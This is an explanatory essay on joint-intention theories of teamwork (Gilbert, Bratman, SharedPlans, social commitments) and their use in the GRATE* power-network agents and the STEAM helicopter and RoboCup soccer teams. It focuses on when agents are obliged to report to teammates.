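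Neither of them treats notice as a separate question from permission. Yet one of Gilbert's own examples suggests that two people can give up the right to be asked for permission and still keep the right to be told. Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue, and they walk along together for as long as it suits them both. When Patty has had enough, she doesn't need Fred's consent, but she still tells him, "I'm stopping here". If she had slipped away while he was mid-sentence, he would probably have felt badly treated.

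On Bratman's view, José may well have wronged Marta, but for a familiar moral reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Bratman relies on a principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, roughly that people should meet the expectations they intentionally create in others about their conduct. José let Marta count on his company, so he should at least have warned her. Two people who fall into step by accident for half a block have given no such assurance, and Bratman sees no obligation between them.

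Gilbert has two objections to this. Expectations and reliance come after the shared intention, so they can't explain obligations that seem to be part of it from the start. And a moral principle can show that José was required to act in a certain way without showing that Marta had the standing to demand it as something owed to her. Bratman challenges Gilbert's own view with cases of people doing terrible things together. If a pillager and a lazy plunderer are raiding a village, it seems wrong to say that the plunderer owes the pillager more effort. Gilbert answers that the plunderer does owe it, but that the obligation is not a moral one and he should not honour it.

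The disagreement is clearest when both walkers are insincere. Suppose Marta and José agree to walk to the bank while each secretly intends to stop on the way. Gilbert holds that they still have a collective goal. Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, replies that their actual intentions would explain a breakdown in coordination, and he concludes that what people owe each other and what explains their behaviour are separate questions. This seems right about reporting. To predict whether José will tell Marta that the bank is shut, we need to know what he intends. An obligation helps only if he recognises it and acts on it.

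### Intending that the group succeed

The computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus also explained group activity in terms of individual attitudes, but for use in designing software. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (1996), they call the result a SharedPlan, a term from earlier work by Grosz and Candace Sidner. Members of a group have a SharedPlan when they mutually believe in at least part of a recipe, a set of steps that would achieve what they are doing. Each member also intends that the group carry out the whole action and that the others succeed in their steps, and individuals or subgroups have plans for the steps.

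In their running example of a dinner, Kate will make an appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. The plan is full once they have worked out every step, down to actions that someone can simply perform. Until then it is partial, an intermediate state that a joint persistent goal doesn't have. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without having a recipe, in which case her plan includes finding one, perhaps by ringing her mother. A plan can also become more partial. If Dan finds that he can't make the lasagne, the main course is undecided again, and they may need a new recipe for the dinner.

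SharedPlans use two kinds of intention. An agent can *intend to* do only its own actions. It must believe that it can do them, and it must work out how. It can also *intend that* something be the case, including that a partner succeed. Kate intends to make the appetiser and intends that Dan be able to make the lasagne, but she doesn't have to plan his cooking for him. Both kinds are subject to the same rule against conflict. Without its references to time and context, the rule amounts to this:

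```
BEL(G, CONF(α, β))  →  ¬(INT(G, α) ∧ INT(G, β))
```

An agent G cannot intend both α and β if G believes that they conflict. The rule applies to both kinds of intention that INT covers, intending to act and intending that something be so. Suppose Kate and Dan own one lasagne pan, and Kate is thinking of making spinach squares, which also need it. If she knows that Dan needs the pan, she cannot intend to make the squares, because she also intends that he succeed. The rule does not apply if she doesn't know that he needs it.

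This is why intending that a partner succeed leads partners to talk usefully before any goal has ended. Dan has a reason to mention the pan because he intends that the whole dinner succeed. If his egg whites won't whip, Kate has a reason to discuss the problem with him and to leave the mixer alone while he needs it. Grosz and Kraus also say that intending-that supports the coordination of status updates. On the walk, José would have a reason to warn Marta about a closed pavement ahead even if they could still reach the bank, though a joint persistent goal alone would not yet require him to say anything.

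The same derivation works less well for the silent exit. If Dan burns the lasagne, he still intends that dinner succeed, so he has a reason to tell Kate. But if José has lost interest in the whole walk, he no longer intends that it succeed, and he loses any reason to speak that depended on that intention. A similar problem arises if he believes that the walk has become pointless. To have a reason to speak, he would need some wider purpose, such as not wasting Marta's afternoon. Under joint intentions theory he needs no such purpose, because believing that the goal is over already commits him to reporting it.

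SharedPlans also require more reasoning. An agent must check each new intention against its own plans and against whatever it intends that others achieve, and it misses some conflicts because it doesn't fully know its partners' plans. The formal theory has four intention operators and five kinds of plan, and Grosz and Kraus acknowledge that it is significantly more complex than the alternatives. Like Smith and Cohen, they present their formulas as a specification for designers. Charles Rich and Candace Sidner later used the SharedPlan approach to build COLLAGEN, a toolkit for software assistants that work with a person on a shared task.

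### What an outsider could check

All these accounts except Gilbert's explain joint action through what the participants believe and intend. Munindar Singh, another computer scientist, rejects this approach in *Group Intentions* (1990). He objects to theories such as Cohen and Levesque's partly because mutual belief takes a great deal of communication, and agents cannot reach it at all when messages may get lost or take arbitrarily long. He also doubts that members of a group must always announce that they have dropped an intention, which he calls "only a special convention". A crew that builds the walls of a house may move to its next job without caring about the roof, and the building team as a whole can still intend to put the roof on. He suspects the theories fit conversation, where the main effects are on the participants' minds, better than they fit group action in general.

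One of Singh's objections is that a group with one member should have the same intentions as that member, but the mutual-belief definition gives the group an endless series of beliefs about its own intention. These extra levels of belief add nothing for the idealised agents of joint intentions theory, as Theorem 1 in the previous section shows, but the objection does apply to real systems, which may not know their own beliefs and goals.

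Singh's more lasting complaint concerns point of view. Words like "belief" and "intention" are useful for describing complex systems, but he wants them tied to how a system works and what an observer can see it do. In 1990 he defined a group's intentions through its internal structure and the strategies its members follow. He later argued that nobody outside an agent can check whether it has the mental states a definition requires, and proposed social commitments instead. In a social commitment, a debtor owes an action to a creditor. The debtor discharges the commitment by doing what was promised, and the creditor can release the debtor from it. If José agrees to walk Marta to the bank, he is the debtor and she is the creditor, whatever either of them privately wants. She can release him by saying, "Go home, I'll be fine."

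The table shows what an observer on the pavement would need to know to fault José, and how much of that they could see or hear.

| Account | What the observer needs to know | What the observer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Joint persistent goal | Whether José still wanted to reach the bank, or wanted Marta to know that the walk was over | That he left in silence. He might still mean to tell her later. |
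| Joint commitment as a debt | Whether both were ready to walk together and showed it, and whether they had an understanding that either could leave | The invitation, the reply and the fact that José did not ask. Readiness may be feigned, and an understanding may be tacit. |
| Shared intention plus a moral principle | What each intended, and whether José led Marta to count on him | Any assurance he gave. Observation cannot show that the principle is correct. |
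| SharedPlan | Whether José intended that the walk succeed | Warnings, help and avoided conflicts, which are evidence of the intention but do not prove it |
| Social commitment | What José undertook, and whether Marta released him | All of it, if they spoke openly |

The social-commitment account works well here because it leaves out what the other accounts try to explain. An observer who knows what José is obliged to do still cannot tell whether he will do it, or whether he would help Marta if she stumbled.

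They also run into difficulty when a partner owes a report. José must report when he learns that the bank is shut, but an observer generally can't see him learn it. Marta could ask him to promise something visible, that he will not leave without telling her. José breaks this promise when he turns down the side street. But if he reads on his phone that the bank is shut and keeps walking beside her without telling her, he has kept the promise and she still doesn't know.

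## GRATE*: joint intentions in electricity network management

The designer of a software agent can inspect what the agent has learned and write a rule that makes it send messages about certain discoveries. Nicholas Jennings built GRATE, a framework for making separate programs cooperate, without such a rule and later saw the need for one. *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) describes how GRATE's agents lost track of each other. They kept working on goals that one of them knew to be obsolete, put requests aside for more important work without telling whoever had asked, and waited for the results of tasks that others had abandoned.

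GRATE's agents exchanged help but never formed a team. In its successor, GRATE*, Jennings gave them joint intentions. He started from Cohen and Levesque's joint persistent goal and added a commitment to the method the team had agreed on.

### Finding a fault in the network

Jennings took his test problem from Iberdrola, a Spanish electricity company. Its northern control centre ran a high-voltage network covering 100,000 square kilometres and checked the state of 20,000 breakers, switches and relays at least every ten seconds. After an unexpected disconnection, the engineers had to work out what had failed before they could restore the supply. A wrong or slow decision could damage the network and shut it down for several hours.

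Iberdrola already had several programs to help with this, but they were too large for Jennings to use directly, so he worked with simulations of three of them. The monitoring agent (in his terms, the Control System Interface) collects alarm messages and decides whether they come from planned maintenance or a real disturbance. The diagnosis agent (the Alarm Analysis Agent) looks for the faulty element. It quickly draws up a long list of suspects, then slowly checks them one at a time. The blackout agent (the Blackout Area Identifier) works out which elements are out of service. The fault must lie among these, so the diagnosis agent can remove every other element from its list.

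Under the original GRATE, the monitoring agent sometimes reported a fault and then discovered that there wasn't one, while the other two agents kept diagnosing it. Jennings could have added an entry recording that those agents wanted to be told when this happened, but he considered this ad hoc because the designer would have to predict every such case. He wanted the monitoring agent to work out for itself that the team no longer had a reason to look for a fault, and to tell the others because they were its teammates.

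### Separate commitments to the goal and the recipe

In Jennings's model, which he called joint responsibility, team members commit to a shared goal and to a recipe, the agreed steps for reaching it. In the GRATE* version of the fault search, the blackout agent identifies the affected area while the diagnosis agent draws up its list of suspected faults. Meanwhile, the monitoring agent watches for network changes that would invalidate the diagnosis. The diagnosis agent then makes its detailed check.

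In a later article, Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions*, distinguishes a commitment, which is a pledge to do something, from a convention, which is a rule for reconsidering the pledge. He thought that Cohen and Levesque had fused the two by building a fixed set of exit conditions into the definition of commitment. His own convention treats the goal and the recipe differently:

| | Goal | Recipe |
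|---|---|---|
| Grounds for dropping it | The team has met the goal, can never meet it, or no longer has its reason for pursuing it. | The recipe will not produce the desired result, the team cannot carry it out, or someone has not carried it out properly. |
| What the member tells the others | That the goal has succeeded, or that they need to abandon it | That it is no longer committed to the recipe or, after a delay, what the new timings are |
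| What happens next | Members drop the recipe as well. | The same members look for a new recipe. If they can't find one, they try a different team, and if that fails too, they drop the goal. |

A joint persistent goal alone does not require any of the reports in the right-hand column. A member who learned that the agreed method was useless, but still thought the goal achievable, would keep the goal without having to tell its partners. They could then continue with steps that no longer help achieve it.

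Jennings requires every team to follow a minimum convention, under which a member who leaves to pursue the same goal alone must also tell the others, even though the goal has not ended. When a member learns that a colleague's commitment has changed, it must work out whether the joint commitment is still viable.

Agents that have related tasks but are not a team can use weaker conventions. In one of Jennings's examples, designed for a network with little capacity for messages, an agent that gives up a task always tells the agents that need its results to proceed. It also tells agents that would have found the results helpful but not essential, but only if the network is not overloaded.

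### How the organiser forms a team

Jennings also had to supply a procedure for assembling a team. In GRATE*, the agent that first detects the need for joint action becomes the organiser. Any agent can take this role. In the fault search, the diagnosis agent does.

The organiser counts the steps in the recipe that it cannot do alone. If there are none, it works by itself, and if there are only a few, it makes ordinary requests for help. It sets up a team only when the number exceeds a threshold set by the designer, because planning together takes a lot of resources.

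Team formation has two phases. The diagnosis agent, as organiser, first asks the agents it thinks could contribute whether they are willing. It tells them the reason for the joint action, the expected outcome and who else it is asking. An agent that says yes also accepts the convention, without the organiser having to spell it out. The organiser then picks the smallest group of willing agents that can do the work. A smaller team needs fewer messages, and Jennings reasoned that an agent with a larger share of the task would lose more by defaulting.

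In the second phase, the organiser sets the timetable one step at a time, in order. It might ask the blackout agent to begin at time 19. If the blackout agent is busy then, it can offer time 22, and the organiser can accept and delay the later steps. Once all the agents have agreed, the organiser sends the final timetable to the whole team.

The organiser cannot dictate these times because it doesn't know what else the others have committed to do. After the work begins, each member monitors its own part and reports to all the others, and the organiser has no special responsibility for noticing problems.

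### When the recipe fails but the goal stands

Suppose the network's layout changes significantly while the team is looking for a fault. The diagnosis and blackout agents are now using an outdated model of the network, so the agreed steps will not identify the faulty element. But there is still a fault, and the team still has a reason to find it.

Only the monitoring agent can detect the change. In Jennings's simulation, it examines the network in passes of seven processing cycles and recognises the change only at the end of a pass. A rule written for this application then classifies the change as invalidating the recipe. Under a general rule for invalid recipes, which would be the same in any application, the agent stops its own work on the recipe and informs the others, which receive the message one cycle later.

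If the layout changes just after a pass has begun, the diagnosis agent therefore does about eight cycles of useless work before it stops. The blackout agent wastes a similar number if it is still working, but it is active only for the first 15 of the joint action's 68 cycles. Under the convention, the three agents should then look for a new recipe. In Jennings's experiment on this kind of failure, the groups abandoned the joint action without trying to repair it, so he measured only how quickly the members stopped.

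### Comparison with looser forms of cooperation

Jennings compared joint responsibility with two other ways of organising the same three agents. In the groups he called implicit, the agents formed no joint intentions. Each made its own plans and sent others any information that its model of them listed as useful. In selfish groups, the agents formed teams and agreed on recipes just as the responsible ones did. But when a selfish agent discovered that the joint action was doomed, it stopped work and, to save effort, told nobody.

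The selfish agent resembles the driver who leaves a convoy without signalling, which could not be counted as a broken commitment under the 1990 definition. Jennings describes the pledge and the convention separately, so he could build an agent that makes the pledge but lacks the rule about reporting, and measure the damage caused by the missing rule.

His measure was wasted effort, the number of cycles between the event that caused the problem and the moment when an agent stopped its part of the joint work. He caused four kinds of failure at different points in the 68-cycle action:

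| What went wrong | Who could detect it | Joint responsibility | Implicit groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault was temporary or had never existed. | Monitoring agent | The others stopped one cycle after it did. | Same as joint responsibility | The others worked on until their tasks were finished. |
| Too much data was missing for a diagnosis. | Diagnosis agent | The others stopped when told, but detection could take a long time. | The monitoring agent ran until an 80-cycle cut-off. | Same as implicit groups |
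| The network's layout changed. | Monitoring agent | The others stopped one cycle after it did. | Same as joint responsibility | The others worked on until their tasks were finished. |
| The monitoring agent lost its supply of data. | Monitoring agent | The others stopped when told. | The others carried on. | Same as implicit groups |

The implicit groups did as well as the responsible groups in two of the four cases. In those two cases, the failure involved information about the network, which the monitoring agent passed on anyway. In the other two, an agent found that it could not do its part. The other agents in implicit groups did not receive this information, because agents in these groups did not normally report their own progress, to avoid sending too many reports.

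These results favour a general commitment to report over a fixed list of signals, but only for events missing from the list. A designer who had thought to include "I cannot complete my diagnosis" would have reduced the difference. GRATE* also needs a list, since the designer must identify the events in each application that make a goal or recipe fail. This list is easier to draw up because the model supplies the categories and the designer does not have to work out who would want to know about each event.

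Reporting could not make up for slow detection. When too much data was missing, the diagnosis agent detected this only after finishing its current task, and its detailed check was very long. So even the responsible team could waste substantial effort before any member had something to report.

The table may overstate the advantage of joint responsibility when the data supply is lost. Jennings points out that the diagnosis and blackout agents might reasonably continue without anyone monitoring the network, in the hope that nothing important changes. Yet his measure counts all their work after the failure as waste, so some of the advantage may come from stopping work that was still worth doing.

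In a fifth experiment, on delays, Jennings gave the agents extra jobs that each lasted three cycles and could displace lower-priority steps in the joint recipe. He averaged the results over 100 runs. Responsible agents told each other about delays, so a member waiting for a colleague could do something else. In the implicit groups, the waiting member sat idle. The joint action finished later as the number of extra jobs rose, but the delay grew more slowly in the responsible groups, and their members' effort hardly changed. Jennings had made the steps more dependent on one another for this experiment, and he acknowledged that the difference would have been smaller in the original scenario.

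He also varied the chance that something would go wrong from 0 to 100%. Overall, he concluded that GRATE* groups remained highly coherent even in the most unpredictable conditions.

### The costs and the size of the test

Joint responsibility adds the most overhead before the work starts, during a negotiation that implicit groups skip. Jennings's formula for scheduling the first step allows two message delays for each step done by an agent other than the organiser, one more for the final announcement, and time to process the messages. The fault search has two such steps, so with a delay of one cycle per message, it starts five cycles later, plus processing time.

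The wasted-effort figures count only work on the fault itself, not the effort of coordinating, and the four failure experiments put no limit on how long agents could reason about coordination. The figures therefore don't show the effort that a selfish agent was supposed to save by staying silent. Jennings examined coordination effort in separate experiments by slowing the messages and restricting the agents' reasoning. Slow messages are bound to hurt a responsible team, since the recipient continues obsolete work until the message arrives.

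GRATE* does not establish mutual belief in the strict sense. Like Singh, Jennings accepts that this is impossible when messages are unreliable, and he describes the exchange of reports as an approximation to a shared state of mind. The approximation was good in his simulator because messages had a fixed delay. He tested failures of goals and recipes but did not test failures of the communication channel.

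To choose a team, the organiser also relies on accurate knowledge of what the other agents can do. Jennings thought this reasonable in industrial control, where the same programs work together for long periods, but less so where agents come and go.

With only three agents, an agent needed just two messages to inform the others. The work also had a simple structure, with one shared goal and one recipe in which each step belonged to a single agent. If identifying the blackout area had itself required a team, that team would have needed its own joint goal and recipe, and someone would have had to decide which of its failures mattered to the larger group. Tambe designed STEAM for such deeper hierarchies.

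## STEAM: joint intentions in simulated helicopter and soccer teams

In October 1995, Milind Tambe and his colleagues at the University of Southern California entered a company of simulated attack helicopters in a three-day virtual military exercise. A separate software agent piloted each helicopter. On a typical mission, the company flew to a holding point and waited while one or two scouts went ahead to check the battle position, the place from which the company would attack. The others moved up when a scout told them it had finished checking.

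During the exercise a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. In another case, the commander recognised that the mission was complete and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position. Tambe explains in *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (1996) that each pilot coordinated with a single partner, and the commander had lost its partner in the fighting.

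Each pilot had about 1,000 rules, including some for particular situations, such as one telling the scout to report after scouting. Tambe's group at first wrote a new instruction for every failure it discovered, but more failures appeared as the missions grew more complex. In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe lists nine of these failures from 1995 and 1996. In one, only the scout survived the flight to the holding point, but it still scouted the battle position and then waited for the rest of the company. In another, every helicopter ran out of ammunition, and the company failed to infer that its mission could not continue.

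Tambe's solution was STEAM (a "Shell for Teamwork"), a set of general teamwork rules that the pilots use alongside their rules about flying and fighting. Like GRATE*, it builds on joint intentions theory. STEAM also has to keep track of who is doing what, because a helicopter company can split into subteams with their own goals, and decide when a report is worth sending, because breaking radio silence can endanger a mission.

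### Team operators and the team state

The pilots ran on Soar, a general architecture for intelligent agents. A Soar agent acts by selecting operators, which are plans with rules for when to begin, what to do and when to stop. Operators form a hierarchy. For example, a pilot executing a mission may select an operator for following the flight plan and, below that, one for flying at low level.

In the original software, every operator described what one pilot was doing. The pilots had no way to represent that attacking was a joint activity of the company, while hiding behind a ridge was an individual one. There were also activities that no single pilot performed in full, such as when the scouts checked the battle position while the others waited.

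STEAM adds team operators, which describe what a team or subteam is doing. When the members select one, they form a joint intention to carry it out. They can then select more team operators or individual operators beneath it. For example, a helicopter company's joint intention to execute its mission may lead to a joint intention to attack, and each pilot then forms its own intention to use its weapons. This hierarchy can have many levels, and it changes as the mission proceeds.

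Team operators also changed what counted as success. In the 1995 exercise, some helicopters at the back of a formation failed to recognise that the company had reached a waypoint because, by their own measurements, they had not reached it themselves. With a team operator, the waypoint counts as reached when the team arrives, which may mean that the first few helicopters come close to it.

Each pilot has a private state, containing its own beliefs, and a team state, which is its model of what the team mutually believes. The team state initially includes the team's members, its radio channels and the name of its leader. The pilots share no memory, so a company of eight has eight copies of the team state. To keep the copies consistent, STEAM lets a pilot change its copy only through a team operator belonging to that team.

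The program can therefore tell whether the reporting commitment applies by checking whether a fact that would end a team operator is in a pilot's private state but not in its team state.

### Starting and stopping together

The pilots form a joint intention through Smith and Cohen's exchange of request and confirmation. In STEAM, the leader broadcasts the request, and the other members take turns broadcasting their commitments. If the joint intention has not formed within a time limit, the leader repeats the request. STEAM has no negotiation procedure, so a member that initially disagrees with the leader accepts the leader's choice.

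A pilot cannot end a team operator just because it privately believes that the activity is over. It must first update the team state, which normally means telling the others. Suppose a pilot spots enemy tanks while the company is flying home. This matches a condition that makes the flight plan unachievable, and the team state contains nothing about the tanks. The pilot therefore creates a goal to communicate and broadcasts a message like this one from Tambe's article:

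```
ν4 terminate-JPG fly-flight-plan evade tank elaborations 61000 41000 right
```

The sender is pilot ν4, and JPG stands for joint persistent goal. The message ends the team's commitment to the flight plan so that the company can evade a tank. The words after "elaborations" give the tank's coordinates and direction. The pilot does not take evasive action alone, because the team is jointly committed to the flight plan until the pilot sends the message.

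The reporting commitment explains why an agent tells its teammates that the flight plan is over, but not why it also sends the coordinates. It sends those because the designer separately declared that the evasion operator needs them. Tambe notes that agents using SharedPlans could infer from their intentions that teammates needed this information, but they would have to do more reasoning. STEAM also limits reports about the end of a subteam's activity to that subteam's members, since only they need to know.

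### When a member cannot report

A scout that has crashed cannot tell anyone that it has crashed. The others must work this out for themselves, and STEAM helps them by recording how the team's activity depends on its members' roles. A role is the part of the activity that an individual or subteam carries out. The designer can specify three kinds of relation:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
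| AND | The team operator succeeds only if every role does. | Scouts must check the battle position and the others must wait. |
| OR | The team operator succeeds if at least one role does. | The company can go on attacking while at least one helicopter can still fire. |
| Dependency | One member can perform its role only if another performs its own. | A pilot following in formation depends on the lead helicopter. |

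Designers can combine these relations. If an activity needs C and either A or B, the team can still perform it after losing A or B, but not after losing both or losing C.

The pilots also need evidence that a role has failed, such as the sight of a wrecked helicopter or a message. If nobody holds a role, or every member of the subteam responsible for it is out of action, STEAM infers that nobody will perform it. In other cases a pilot has to infer a teammate's actions from its movements, which is harder.

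When a role failure makes a team operator unachievable, STEAM starts a repair, which is itself a team operator. The members are therefore jointly committed to the repair, and any member that finds a solution, or finds that there is none, must tell the others. If a single role's failure caused the problem, the members look for a substitute with the right abilities, excluding any candidate whose current role is critical to the team. The substitute then announces that it is taking over and drops any less important commitments that conflict with its new role.

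Tambe's 1996 paper on a forerunner of STEAM gives an example in which a team loses its scout. Five helicopters, Cheetah41 to Cheetah45, are on a mission, and Cheetah41 is both commander and scout. When it crashes, Cheetah43 takes over scouting because it is the only survivor that can scout. Cheetah42 becomes commander because it is next in the chain of command.

In joint intentions theory, a joint persistent goal ends as soon as one member gives it up. Under that rule, a company of eight helicopters would abandon its whole mission if the enemy shot down one of them. Tambe changed the rule so that the team's commitment survives the loss of a member unless that member's role is critical or an agreed convention requires the team to stop. The commitment still ends for everyone if a member announces that the goal itself has terminated.

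If the team finds no substitute, or if no member can perform its role, STEAM declares a complete failure. This is also a team operator, so the pilots should not take this step without consulting one another. For the attack company, complete failure means returning to base.

### How STEAM deals with the nine failures

Tambe matches each failure on his list to the part of STEAM that addresses it:

| Failure | Relevant part of STEAM | What should happen now |
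|---|---|---|
| The commander flew home alone after a battle. | Reporting before ending a team operator | The commander makes it mutually believed that the battle is over. |
| The scout crashed, and the company waited for its message. | AND relation between scouting and waiting | The company infers complete failure and returns to base. |
| One pilot processed its orders early and set off alone. | Exchange of commitments | Nobody sets off until all have committed. |
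| Only the scout reached the holding point, and it waited for the others. | AND relation between scouting and waiting | The scout infers complete failure and returns to base. |
| The orders did not assign anyone to scout. | Detection of an empty role, followed by repair | Another subteam takes over the scouting. |
| Some members were busy and missed the commander's instructions. | Exchange of commitments | The team does not begin until these members have committed. |
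| A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, and the company planned a needless detour. | Reporting before ending a team operator | The pilot tells the others that the detour is irrelevant. |
| Everyone ran out of ammunition, but the company did not realise that its mission was over. | OR relation, using members' reports | The company infers that it can no longer attack. |
| Interference from another company blocked a commander's first message. | Exchange of commitments | The leader repeats the message if nobody replies in time. |

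The commitment to report directly fixes only two of the nine failures, the commander's departure and the needless detour. It also helps when the ammunition runs out, because the pilots need one another's reports to discover that nobody can fire. Three others arose because the members had never properly started the activity together. The commitment could not have helped in the remaining three, because the member who would have had to report was dead or the role had never been filled.

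When the scout crashes, the rest of the team now returns to base instead of waiting forever, but the mission still fails. Tambe states that no repair is possible in this case, although Cheetah43 could take over in the 1996 example. Recovery depends on which team members are left and what they can do. Tambe reports that STEAM avoided almost all the earlier teamwork failures in benchmark runs, but he does not give a failure rate for STEAM or the earlier version.

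### When a report is worth its cost

In the theory, the commitment to report holds regardless of a message's drawbacks. Tambe made it apply only when the message's benefits to the team outweighed its drawbacks. He also had pilots look for ways to communicate with fewer drawbacks. For example, a pilot that must keep radio silence could fly over and deliver its news in person.

The rule follows from comparing the team's expected utility if a pilot speaks with its expected utility if the pilot stays silent. Suppose the pilot has learned a fact that ends a team operator. Let B be the benefit to the team of ending the activity together, Cc the penalty for sending a message, and τ (tau) the probability that the teammates do not already know the fact. If the pilot says nothing and they don't know, the team incurs a penalty, Cmt, because its members stop at different times.

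```
Value of speaking  =  B − Cc
Value of silence   =  (1 − τ)·B + τ·(B − Cmt)
                   =  B − τ·Cmt

Speak if  τ·Cmt > Cc
```

The benefit B appears on both sides and cancels out, so the activity's importance matters only through the harm done by poor coordination. The calculation assumes that messages always arrive.

Tambe extended the rule to cases where the pilot is unsure whether an event really ends the activity. A distant tank may or may not threaten the company. Let δ (delta) be the probability that it does, and let Cn be the nuisance caused by stopping everyone for nothing. The pilot should announce termination if

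```
δ·τ·Cmt  >  Cc + (1 − δ)·Cn
```

A pilot can also warn of a possible threat without ending the activity. This weaker message causes no nuisance, but if the threat is real, it helps the team less than a definite announcement would.

The table applies these rules to three cases, using invented numbers. The penalty is 4 for sending a message and 5 for a false termination. Sending a warning instead of an announcement loses 0.5 of the benefit, which the table deducts in full. Each entry is an expected loss, so the pilot should choose the option with the lowest entry in each row.

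| Situation | Silence | Termination message | Threat warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has passed a waypoint (τ 0.05, penalty 10, certain). | **0.5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| A tank makes the route impossible (τ 0.2, penalty 50, certain). | 10 | **4** | 4.5 |
| A tank may make the route impossible (τ 0.2, penalty 50, δ 0.5). | 5 | 6.5 | **4.5** |

The pilots keep quiet about the waypoint because the others have probably noticed it and little will go wrong if they haven't. They announce the certain threat even though the others have probably seen the tank too. For the uncertain threat, a warning is slightly better than silence, but a termination message would be worse. Tambe also uses warnings when a pilot can no longer perform its own role, since the loss of that role may or may not stop the team.

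STEAM rates each quantity as low, medium or high instead of using numbers like these. Under one of its rules, the expected loss from silence is medium when τ is low and the penalty is high. The pilot then speaks if the communication cost is low.

To estimate τ, STEAM assumes that teammates in the same place can see the same things. This is not always true. In the 1995 exercise, only one helicopter at the battle position could see the targets, and the others returned without firing. A pilot that wrongly assumes its teammates can see something will not tell them about it, even when they need to know.

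A similar rule governs the messages that start an activity. Pilots can skip them when they have just finished a joint activity together and only one next step is obvious. They are more likely to exchange messages when several options are equally good or when some members were not involved in the previous activity. Pilots sometimes estimate the risk of skipping the messages differently, and one begins while the others are still waiting for commitments. STEAM's recovery rules then make the early starter stop and commit properly.

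In 1997, Tambe argued that this selectivity does not necessarily violate joint intentions theory. The theory requires members to try to reach mutual belief, and they may do so by watching the same event instead of sending a message. This is a good answer when τ is low, but it does not cover a pilot that is certain its teammates are ignorant and still sends no message because of the message cost. If τ is 1, the penalty is 3 and the message cost is 4, the pilot stays silent under the rule even though the team will certainly not have mutual belief.

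In Tambe's pseudo-code, the pilot adds the fact to its own team state and ends the operator whether or not it has sent a message. If its teammates have missed the fact, their team states now differ from the pilot's, and the pilot no longer has a mismatch of its own that would prompt it to report the fact later. Under the theory, the pilot would have stayed committed until the team mutually believed the fact.

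### Tests with helicopters

Tambe used STEAM, a set of 283 rules, in three settings. Attack was the mission with the scouts. In Transport, escort helicopters protected helicopters that carried simulated troops from ships to a landing zone. RoboCup was a soccer tournament in which each player was a separate software agent.

| Setting | Largest team | Total rules per agent | STEAM rules used | Reuse | Team operators |
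|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 | 1,575 | 283 | First use | 17 |
| Transport | 16 | 1,333 | 283 | 100% | 14 |
| RoboCup | 11 | 454 | 110 | 38% | 11 |

The complete reuse in Transport saved a lot of work, since nobody had to write new rules for coordination or communication. It is weaker evidence of generality, because both settings involved helicopters on military missions in the same simulator. Soccer was a harder test. Players often could not recognise that a teammate had failed at something, such as a pass, and many of the rules for monitoring and repair therefore went unused.

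Tambe also estimated the work needed to give the original pilots the same abilities. Each of Attack's 17 team operators would have needed three separate plans to request, confirm and end a commitment, or 51 in all. Adjusting these for different costs and risks could have raised the total to several hundred. STEAM also made later changes easier. When military experts wanted the company to avoid enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the designers had to program the manoeuvre, but to coordinate it they only had to add one condition under which the flight plan became unachievable.

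The helicopter teams took part in about ten exercises, for which expert human pilots chose the missions and judged the teams favourably. Tambe also ran a more controlled comparison of three communication policies. "Balanced" teams used the cost rule, "cautious" teams always communicated, and "reckless" teams communicated only when the penalty for silence was high.

Four helicopters flew the attack mission under six sets of conditions. The balanced team completed it every time. It sent fewer messages when sending them carried a higher penalty, and it began announcing waypoints when visibility was poor. The cautious team also completed every mission but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because one pilot withheld a message that the others needed. After Tambe changed the radio channels so that the others could hear the missing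 information directly, the team reached the battle position but got stranded there.

With more than six helicopters in Attack, or more than seven in Transport, the cautious team sent so many messages that the simulation could no longer run in real time. This limit was partly due to the hardware, because Tambe ran each team on a single workstation to keep the comparison fair.

In one Transport mission, however, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team used. Tambe accepts that this shows the balanced team's choices could be improved. But when he made the transports arrive late at the meeting point, the balanced team still performed properly and the reckless team did not, which shows that a test in which everything goes to plan can understate the value of communication.

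Sending fewer messages also means that pilots do more work to track other agents. In a typical run of the 1996 version, Tambe found that communication made up about 2% of the operators a pilot selected, compared with a projected 25% if pilots had reported every termination. But about 8% of the operators were now used to track what teammates and other agents were doing, which offset part of the reduction.

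These experiments compare different amounts of communication within STEAM. Tambe did not run the old hand-coded pilots under the same six conditions, so the results do not measure how much of the improvement came from the general model. He reports whether each team completed its mission but not how often it succeeded over repeated runs.

### Tests with soccer players

The soccer team, ISIS, finished third out of more than 30 teams in the simulation league at RoboCup-97. Each player could see only what was in front of it, so teammates often had different information. *Using an Explicit Model of Teamwork in RoboCup*, by Tambe, Adibi and colleagues, describes how this affected the three players defending the goal. They normally carried out a team operator for positioning themselves and watching for the ball. If one of them saw the ball close by, it declared this operator irrelevant, and all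 three switched to intercepting and clearing the ball. When one saw that the ball was far enough away, it told the others, and they returned to their positions.

The players spoke in these exchanges because one of them had privately learned that a shared activity was over. Nobody had written special signals for the exchanges. The players did not use STEAM's rules for taking over a failed teammate's role. A midfielder could in principle have replaced a closely marked forward, but the players could not reliably recognise that the forward needed replacing.

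*Experiences acquired in the design of RoboCup teams*, by Marsella, Adibi and colleagues, describes STEAM's contribution to performance as a key unresolved issue. Winning matches did not show that STEAM was responsible, so the researchers measured its contribution by raising the communication cost in STEAM until the players sent no messages. This effectively switched STEAM off, because ISIS used only the parts of it that depend on communication.

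In *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts*, Tambe, Kaminka and colleagues report ISIS's results against two strong opponents from 1997. A positive figure means ISIS outscored its opponent on average.

| ISIS team and opponent | With messages | Without messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 team against Andhill97 | −3.38 | −4.36 | Significant improvement (p = 0.032) |
| 1997 team against CMUnited97 | +3.27 | +1.73 | Significant improvement (p = 0.022) |
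| 1998 team against both opponents | | | No significant improvement |

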